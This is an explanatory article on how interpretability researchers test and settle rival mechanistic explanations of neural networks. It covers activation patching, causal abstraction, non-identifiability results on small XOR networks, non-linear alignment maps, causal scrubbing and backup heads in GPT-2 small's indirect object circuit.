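# How researchers resolve disputes over mechanistic interpretations of neural networks

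## What are researchers disputing when they dispute a mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network to work out which parts carry out which steps of a computation, and a claim about this is called a mechanistic interpretation. Sometimes several groups study the same network, or networks trained in the same way on the same task, and publish interpretations that cannot all be true. Researchers have no agreed standard for settling these disputes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) lists the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation among the field's key difficulties.

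### Networks, parts and mechanisms

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic. An input, such as a sentence, enters as lists of numbers. Each layer combines the previous layer's numbers, using stored values called weights, to produce new ones. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. No programmer chooses the procedure that the trained weights carry out, so researchers have to study the network to find it.

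*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean a single position in a layer's list of numbers. A neuron's activation is the number at that position for a given input, but "activation" can also mean the whole list that a larger part of the network produces. Many of the networks in these disputes are transformers, the design behind current language models. Their layers contain attention heads, which mainly move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position.

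Two further terms describe what researchers claim to find among these parts. A feature is a property of the input that researchers say the network represents internally, such as that a word is a person's name. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction that involves many neurons, rather than equating each feature with one neuron. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. The most studied case is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers have traced this ability in GPT-2 small, a language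 model that OpenAI released in 2019, to a circuit of attention heads.

A mechanistic interpretation goes further than a description of behaviour, which records only the output for each input. Two networks can agree on every input in a test and still compute their answers differently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Its correct sums did not reveal this. The difference can also matter in practice. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a language model that refuses a request does so because of an internal concept of toxicity or because the request mentions a demographic group that often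 appears in toxic text. Both explanations would predict the same behaviour on many test prompts but different behaviour on new ones.

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" in different senses, which causes confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses, two of which refer to communities of researchers. Of the two technical uses, the broad one covers any study of a network's internals, while the narrow one requires a causal claim about how intermediate activations turn input into output. Their example of the narrow sense is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to whatever followed an earlier "A". Some researchers require a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the induction head is only part of the explanation, because it leaves out how the network detects the repeating pattern. Two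 people can therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether anyone has explained the behaviour. The disputes that experiments can decide mostly concern causal claims in the narrow sense.

### Ablation and activation patching

A causal claim about a network is unusually easy to test, because a researcher can overwrite any activation partway through a computation and let the rest run normally. In the simplest version, ablation, the researcher removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

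The trouble with ablation is that it is blunt. While a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that damages any of these may spoil the answer. Activation patching changes one thing and holds the others still. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

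1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one chosen part with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched run yields "Paris", the chosen part carries information that separates the two prompts. The effect is usually partial, so researchers put a number on it. A common score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate next word before it converts scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery is then

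recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

Suppose the clean run scores 3.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run 2.0. The recovery is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so restoring one part closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. The recovery is not the part's share of the work, because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and the recoveries of different parts need not add up to 1. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses a variant of the formula, notes that scores can fall outside this range. In the example, a patched score of 4.0 would give 1.25. A part late in the network may score 1 by itself because everything relevant has already flowed into it.

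Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, pasting corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring clean activations shows which are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting them shows which are necessary to keep it. If the behaviour depends on a part C that fires only when A and B are both in their clean state, restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm because B still makes C fire. Two careful teams who patch in opposite directions can therefore identify different parts of the same circuit as important.

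The choice of prompts limits the result in a similar way. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each ending "is the leader of", locates the parts of the network that process the leader's identity. It misses any part whose role is to make the answer a country, because that role is the same in both sentences.

### Matching a simple algorithm to a network

To claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, a researcher has to do more than list the network's important parts. They have to say where in the network each intermediate result is stored, and show that changing the activation there has the same effect as changing that result in the algorithm. This relation is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network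 adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third.

The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). The researcher then runs it on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at the supposed location, and pastes it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If that location holds the partial sum, the network should add the original 3 to the pasted 4 + 5 and output 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis. This procedure is activation patching, and it is useful in a dispute because the hypothesized algorithm gives an exact prediction for every swap.

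A single swap is weak evidence because a rival hypothesis may predict the same output. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the location holds the sum of the second and third numbers. It predicts 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. If the saved activation comes from (4, 5, 7) instead, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but the rival predicts 13. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network's output to match the hypothesis's prediction for all pairs of inputs. They contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from the activations. A probe can succeed by using information that the network itself never uses, and they construct a simple network in which this happens.

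Complex networks rarely match a proposed algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree. This share can be well below the network's ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network with two true-or-false inputs that gave the right answer for all four input combinations but matched the proposed algorithm on only 81.25% of swaps. The algorithm had two intermediate variables, each tested on the sixteen ordered pairs of those combinations, and six of the thirty-two swaps came out wrong. The network was therefore not running that algorithm in the places where the researchers had looked for it.

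### Four kinds of dispute

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several questions that a study can leave open: how far a result depends on the measurement, whether the researcher has chosen the right unit of analysis, whether the network uses the information it represents, what a causally relevant part does, and how the parts work together. The paper offers these as guidance for single studies, but different studies can also disagree about any of them. Sorting these disputes into four kinds helps in settling them.

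Some disputes are about which algorithm a network runs. For example, researchers who studied small networks trained to multiply the elements of a mathematical group reached different conclusions about which algorithm the networks had learned.

Other disputes are about which parts of a network matter. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the indirect object circuit under thousands of combinations of settings, with each setting taken from a published implementation. The median overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 4%.

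A dispute can also be about what a unit represents, as in the long argument over whether single neurons have single meanings.

Finally, a critic may accept that the analysis gave the reported result but argue that the method, not the network, produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of a language model with random weights.

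The boundaries are not sharp, and a dispute may cross them. Earlier work on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject's words, and found a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a different one instead, the peak no longer stood out. The two results seemed to disagree about which layers matter. Zhang and Nanda also suspected that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, which is a claim about the method. They did not go as far as calling the original peak an illusion.

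### How a dispute can end

In a dispute over a mechanism, one side may be wrong, both may have described parts of something larger that a better account would cover, or the question as framed may have no single answer. The evidence needed to establish any of these depends on what the dispute is about.

When researchers dispute which algorithm a network uses, refuting an account requires a swap for which the rival accounts predict different outputs. Researchers must therefore state their algorithms precisely enough to derive predictions from them. Absorption is harder to recognise, because it can be unclear whether two accounts in different vocabularies describe the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, which at least gives the parties something definite to check. If the accounts differ but both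 pass every test the parties accept, the evidence does not identify one algorithm, and the question of which is the true one is ill-posed until somebody devises a further test.

A claim about which parts matter fails if a researcher corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and the behaviour disappears, because the circuit must then be missing something. Rival claims may be compatible. In the indirect object circuit, ablating certain important heads causes backup heads to take over their function. One team may report that the original heads produce the behaviour and another that removing them impairs it less than expected, and an account that includes the backups explains both findings. But if a network contains several pathways that each suffice for the behaviour, a dispute over which one is *the* circuit has no correct answer.

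The simplest way to refute a claim about what a unit means is to change its activation and show that the behaviour tied to the label stays the same. If the unit is a polysemantic neuron, competing labels can be absorbed into a broader account, since each side may have noticed one of several things the neuron responds to. The question can also be ill-posed if the unit is the wrong object to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Individual features changed between training runs, while the broader subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Researchers who dispute the meaning of one such feature may therefore be disputing something that another training run would not have produced.

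If a critic says that a finding is an artefact, researchers can test this by repeating the analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights. If the finding is just as strong there, the critic is right. Often the outcome is less clear, as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where a comparison of this kind for probes eliminated some findings and reduced the size of others. The paper also describes a problem that more data cannot fix, in which researchers measure a different quantity from the one their claim is about. If one side shows that sentiment can be read from the activations and the other denies that the network computes sentiment, both may be right, and they need to agree on a question before an experiment can help them.

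Researchers' willingness to accept that a question is ill-posed depends partly on what they think explanations are for. Realists think there is one true algorithm to find, so if two explanations survive testing, more experiments are needed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that explanations are models to be judged by how well they support prediction and control, so more than one can be acceptable. It still recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways each suffice, since these may distinguish explanations that earlier tests could not.

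## Why can rival explanations fit the same network?

When two explanations of a network contradict each other, testing can eliminate at least one of them only if the tests are strict enough. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions fix its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the term and asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation of a given behaviour. They chose networks small enough for a computer to list and check every candidate explanation, and found that the criteria almost never narrowed the candidates to one.

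### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It is trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A single layer cannot compute XOR, so the network has to compute something simpler first. Explaining the network means identifying which intermediate logic gates it uses and which neurons implement them.

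Researchers look for such explanations in one of two orders. In what Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", they first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", they start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for places that could hold its intermediate results.

The two strategies use different criteria. A circuit passes if it still gives the right answers after the researcher deletes the rest of the network. An interpretation of that circuit passes if, for each neuron, some cutoff on the activation reproduces the values of the gate assigned to it. An algorithm passes if the network behaves as the algorithm predicts under every swap of activations, as causal abstraction requires.

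The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, giving 45,543 explanations in all. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed, and together they fit the network in 159 ways.

### Two ways to build XOR

For example, one way to compute XOR is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), which means "at least one, but not both". Another is NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), which means "neither both nor none". Both produce the same outputs through different intermediate values.

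| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | First output | A AND B | NOT (A OR B) | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a second XOR network of the same size, both formulas passed the swap test. The neuron that holds NOT (A AND B) under the first formula holds A AND B under the second. No swap can distinguish between the two formulas, because each value is the negation of the other.

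A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that this is one algorithm in two notations. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on this second network, and the swap test ruled out all but four. All four rely on the same two facts, whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. The test did not settle where the network holds "at least one", since either of two neurons could hold it.

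The circuit-first search produced rival interpretations that are harder to dismiss. One circuit in the second network had 24 valid interpretations, which disagree about two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q. Each neuron's activation is at one extreme when both inputs are 0, at the other when both are 1, and at a middle level when the inputs differ. To read a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to group these three levels into two. Depending on the cutoff, either neuron can be read as computing "not both" or "neither". In one interpretation, P computes "not both" and Q computes "neither", and in another the roles are reversed. Both interpretations give the correct XOR output for all four inputs.

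These two interpretations imply different results for a swap. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and pastes in P's activation from (0, 0). If P holds "not both", its value is 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 1. If P holds "neither", its value changes from 0 to 1 and the output should fall to 0. The network might also do something that fits neither account. A swap could refute at least one of the interpretations, but the circuit-first criteria don't include a swap test. Some of the 45,543 explanations of the first network probably survived because of this omission. It cannot explain the 159 fits from the algorithm-first search, since those had already passed every swap.

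### What happens if any mapping is allowed

In larger networks, an intermediate result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers seldom swap single neurons when they test an algorithm. Instead, they transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and transform the result back. This transformation, called an alignment map, is usually a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

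Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, and fits it perfectly. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so that no information is lost.
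3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces distinct activations in a layer, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do next, and produce activations that lead to that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

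Sutter and colleagues also checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a small MLP decides whether two pairs of inputs have the same relation, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the share of successful swaps dropped in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results are harder to find there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps, so the conclusion about where the network stores these results depended on the choice of map.

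Their more striking experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The algorithm they tested checks whether the names in the indirect object task come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear maps, it fitted untrained models perfectly at every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It did so even though these models cannot do the task and so do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

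One algorithm, which copies the first input and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% under every kind of map on the equality task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it.

Philosophers have long worried that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would rule this out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) interprets the theorem as a stronger form of the old argument, because causal abstraction already includes such requirements.

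### Explanations of a stand-in

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study another source of ambiguity, the gap between a network and the simpler networks that researchers often interpret in its place. These include transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP layer, and sparse autoencoders. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that explanations are non-identifiable.

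Their method starts from a sentence and a range of small changes to it, such as replacing words with synonyms. For each layer, they build a continuous region of activations around the altered versions. A verification program then proves that no single number in the stand-in's output is off by more than an upper bound δ anywhere in that region. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the bound was below 1 on average, but changing the sentence can move the model's own activations by a similar amount. The errors grew in later layers.

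The guarantee holds only within the regions that Ladner and Althoff constructed, and only for one layer at a time. They have not yet been able to combine the layers into a proof about the whole model. Their main results are for GPT-2. Retraining one sparse autoencoder for verification cut the proven bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features provably survived small changes to the input. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

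An explanation can accurately describe a stand-in model but poorly describe the network it approximates. If two teams train different stand-ins and find different features in them, the approximation error may be large enough to account for their disagreement. A tighter bound on that error would reduce how much disagreement it could explain, but would not show which of two algorithms is right when both fit the network exactly.

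### Restricting the mapping

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, and some of their own evidence supports this. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the indirect object task around training step 3,000. A complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training began, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability improved. The linear map therefore seems to track something the model learned.

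But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. The dilemma in their title is that researchers may overlook a real mechanism if they use a narrow class of maps, but can find mechanisms that are not there if they use a wide one.

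Linear maps can also find false mechanisms. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that some linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. More expressive maps increase this risk. In one of the paper's test cases, a more expressive map could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

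Researchers could also require each variable of the algorithm to have its own separate block of the network. One reason to do so, noted in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), is that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is represented. But if the rule is applied to raw neurons, it assumes that meanings line up with neurons, which is doubtful because neurons can be polysemantic. If it is applied after an arbitrary change of coordinates, it excludes nothing, because the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem already satisfy it.

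Testing the map more strictly looks more promising than restricting the map itself. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, it scored poorly. Testing on held-out sentences of the same kind had not exposed the problem. Researchers who defend an algorithm could therefore reasonably be expected to show that the map works on inputs that differ systematically from its training set. This wouldn't guarantee a unique explanation, but it would rule out those that depend on memorised details.

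### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists in other fields also face rival theories that fit the same data, and they choose between them on grounds such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose doing the same for neural networks, and the dispute over group multiplication is one of their motivating cases. They call a property an explanatory virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. Their list of virtues includes accuracy, simplicity, falsifiability and unification, which means accounting for many observations together.

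Researchers can measure simplicity, the obvious tie-breaker between rival explanations, in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They accept that these measures may rank explanations differently and that the field has not yet settled on a definition.

Which of the two XOR formulas is simpler depends on which operations count as basic. If only AND, OR and NOT do, the first formula is simpler because it uses four operations and the second uses five. If NAND ("not both") and NOR ("neither") also count, each formula needs only three. Nothing about the network determines which operations are basic. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason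 to reject an entirely different account. Training also does not always produce the algorithm that people find simplest, as shown by the network that learned modular addition through Fourier transforms.

Another virtue on the list is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it through the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. This penalises accounts that their defenders have patched to save them from awkward results. It can't guarantee a winner, though, because a score can have many local peaks, and two incompatible explanations may each sit on one.

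Fruitfulness, which they define as the probability an explanation gives to data that were not available when someone proposed it, is the virtue most likely to decide a dispute. Unlike simplicity, it doesn't require researchers to agree about taste, but they still need experiments to produce new data for which the rival explanations make different predictions.

### Is prediction and control enough?

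On the pragmatic view, it is acceptable for several explanations to survive as long as they help people predict and control the model. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the two papers on activation patching discussed earlier, is closely associated with this view. Leo Gao, whose research includes training language models with sparse weights to make their circuits easier to interpret, defends the more ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work. Non-identifiability is a much bigger problem for Gao's aim than for Nanda's.

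Under the pragmatic view, some disputes don't matter. Researchers can predict or edit the XOR network without knowing whether a neuron "really" holds A AND B or its negation. The view also rules out many of the spurious explanations that Sutter and colleagues found, since a map that fails on new names is of little use for prediction.

The pragmatic standard settles less when people want to use an explanation in a new way. The two readings of P and Q predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs equally well, but they disagree about what altering P will do, so they are not equally good for someone who plans to alter it. A pragmatist therefore has to state the intended use in advance, including which inputs and interventions it covers. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers state the practical goals of an explanation explicitly. As the range of intended uses widens, the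 pragmatic standard becomes harder to meet and more like the ambitious one. Someone who wants assurance about how a model will behave in untested situations is already close to Gao's position.

### Testing whether two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an interpretation, without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside the circuit, assuming this leaves the interpretation unchanged. They then use a linear measure of similarity to check whether a variant's internal activations are closer to those of its own parent than to those of the other model. The two models score near 1 if the variants are no closer to their own parent, and 0 if they are always closer to it.

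To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Models with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and sorting models compared with counting models scored 0.01. The test can therefore distinguish networks that behave nearly the same, and it gives some indication of how different their algorithms are.

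Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the indirect object task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 for pairs of models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for which Sun and Toneva offer only a tentative explanation.

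The test is of limited use in resolving disputes. If one team studies GPT-2, another studies Pythia, and they report different algorithms, a low score suggests that both could be right. But if they disagree about a single network, there is no second model to compare it with. The teams could build networks that run each proposed algorithm and check which ones the disputed network resembles, but this is practical only for tasks simple enough to program by hand.

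The test also has some of the problems it is meant to avoid. Researchers must know which parts of the network lie outside the circuit before they can make the variants, but Méloux and colleagues found that a network can have many valid circuits. The similarity measure is linear, so it could miss an equivalence that only a non-linear transformation would reveal.

### Do the results carry over to large networks?

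Méloux and colleagues found more rival explanations in larger networks, within the range of sizes they could test. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the denser circuits.

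Training a network to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four, after which there was no clear trend. Language models perform many tasks at once, so there is some reason to hope that they have fewer rival explanations. But the networks tested had only three neurons per hidden layer.

Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They acknowledge that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should explain why. The circuits that Mahale found in GPT-2 small overlap little, so they provide no evidence that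 it disappears.

Large networks have an important advantage here, because they offer more inputs on which rival explanations can make different predictions. XOR has four possible inputs, so researchers can try a swap on only sixteen ordered pairs, whereas a language model accepts an unlimited number of inputs. No one can list every explanation of a language model, and it may be impossible to prove that one is unique, but most disputes involve two or three definite proposals. Researchers can refute one of these by finding a single input and intervention for which its prediction is wrong.

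## What can causal interventions settle?

Most explanations of a network start out as prose, so researchers have devised tests that turn them into predictions about interventions. Three similar tests compare the network with a simpler algorithm, but the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Three ways to test a hypothesis

Researchers call the swaps that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 interchange interventions. A hypothesis consists of an algorithm and its proposed placement in the network, and it fails if the network and the algorithm give different outputs after the same swap. Current versions swap several values at once, because some wrong algorithms pass every test that swaps only one. A failed test does not rule out the algorithm, since the network may run it somewhere else. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation,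 because researchers have to choose which placements to test, and a bad choice can make them miss a structure that exists.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations a researcher can replace without affecting the network's behaviour. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain attention head matters only because it detects whether a name occurs twice. Then the researcher should be able to swap the head's activations between any two prompts that repeat a name. Parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out can take their activations from any prompt. The researcher makes all the permitted replacements together and rejects the hypothesis if performance drops. Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of induction in a small language model and of a network that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

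Causal scrubbing also separates the paths through a network. If a head feeds two later parts, the researcher can replace its output differently for each, to test the claim that the head matters for one but not the other. This makes the test stricter, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full procedure is often impractical.

The third test, locally consistent abstractions, checks the algorithm one step at a time, using a translation from the network's activations into the algorithm's values. The researcher can get the next value either by letting the network compute the step and translating the result, or by translating first and letting the algorithm compute the step. The hypothesis fails if no translation makes the two results agree. In practice, researchers have to learn the translation from data, so they must restrict it, for the reason Sutter and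 colleagues gave about unrestricted maps.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) generalised the theory of causal abstraction in *Causal Abstraction*. The full definition of causal abstraction requires every intermediate value to match after every intervention. Of three related approaches, interchange tests and causal scrubbing check only the final output, and locally consistent abstractions require a match only at the step immediately after a change.

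### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

Suppose a network receives a number x. Two of its parts, U and V, each compute 2x, and the network outputs their average, which is also 2x. A researcher notices only U and proposes that U computes 2x and that the network outputs U's value.

In an interchange test, the researcher runs the network on x = 1 but replaces U's value with 10, its value when x = 5. The hypothesis predicts an output of 10. But V is still 2, so the network outputs (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, and the hypothesis fails.

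In causal scrubbing, V may take its value from any input, because V is not part of the hypothesis. When x = 1 and V takes its value from x = 5, the network outputs 6 instead of 2, which is 4 too high. When x = 5 and V takes its value from x = 1, the network outputs 6 instead of 10, which is 4 too low. The hypothesis fails here too if the researcher measures the error on each input, but it passes if the researcher compares average outputs, because the two errors cancel.

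The hypothesis can also pass as a locally consistent abstraction if the researcher takes both values from the same run. U and V are then always equal, so their average equals U's value and every step matches.

The verdicts differ because the tests suit different purposes. A researcher who wants to know everything that contributes to the output should reject the hypothesis because it omits V, but there is less reason to reject it if the goal is a correct account of how the answer could be obtained on ordinary inputs.

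Other hypotheses get the opposite results. Suppose a network always outputs 0, and the hypothesis is that it adds its inputs at some location and then multiplies the sum by zero. Every swap yields 0 in both the network and the algorithm, so the hypothesis passes both an interchange test and causal scrubbing, even if the network never adds its inputs. It fails as a locally consistent abstraction if the activation at that location carries no information about the sum, because then no translation can recover the sum from the activation.

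Causal scrubbing cannot reject the hypothesis that every part of a network matters, along with all the information in each part. This hypothesis explains nothing, but it permits no replacements, so performance cannot drop. A good score is therefore informative only when the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

The tests also differ in how they score an algorithm that is almost right. Suppose a network simulates a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, and the proposed algorithm does the same with slightly less precise numbers. Each step is almost right, so the locally consistent abstractions test would show a tiny error. The other two tests would show complete failure after a long enough simulation, because small errors grow until the outputs no longer match.

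The three tests probably agree more often than these examples suggest. But when two teams disagree about whether an explanation passed, they may have run different tests, and it helps to check this before looking for a mistake.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The indirect object circuit shows how such tests perform on a network that wasn't designed as an example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads account for most of its ability to identify the indirect object, and that they use a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

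In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads active at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

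Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to another without changing its other connections. They then tested individual heads. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

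Wang and colleagues also used their account to make a prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, mentioning the other name a second time should make errors more likely. They tested this by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something to Mary. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the elimination step in particular, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

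To measure faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, which is 87% as large. They left all the MLPs in place, so the result concerns only the attention heads. A simplified circuit without the negative and backup heads scored about as well, so faithfulness could not show which circuit was the fuller account.

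### When a backup part takes over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. This should have broken the model, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name, and the researchers added eight of these to the circuit.

A simple case with two heads shows why this matters in a dispute. The main head adds 3.0 to the logit difference. The backup head adds nothing while the main head is working, but adds 2.8 when the main head is removed.

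| Heads ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Main head | 2.8 |
| Backup head | 3.0 |
| Both | 0.0 |

A team that ablates one head at a time finds an effect of 0.2 for the main head and none for the backup. It might conclude that neither matters, even though the two together account for the whole behaviour. A null result from a single ablation shows that the network can produce the behaviour without that part, but not that it normally does so.

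Researchers can look for hidden redundancy by measuring a head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to the output, excluding any change in later parts when the head is removed. In the example, the main head's direct effect is 3.0, but ablating it lowers the output by only 0.2. The difference of 2.8 is called self-repair.

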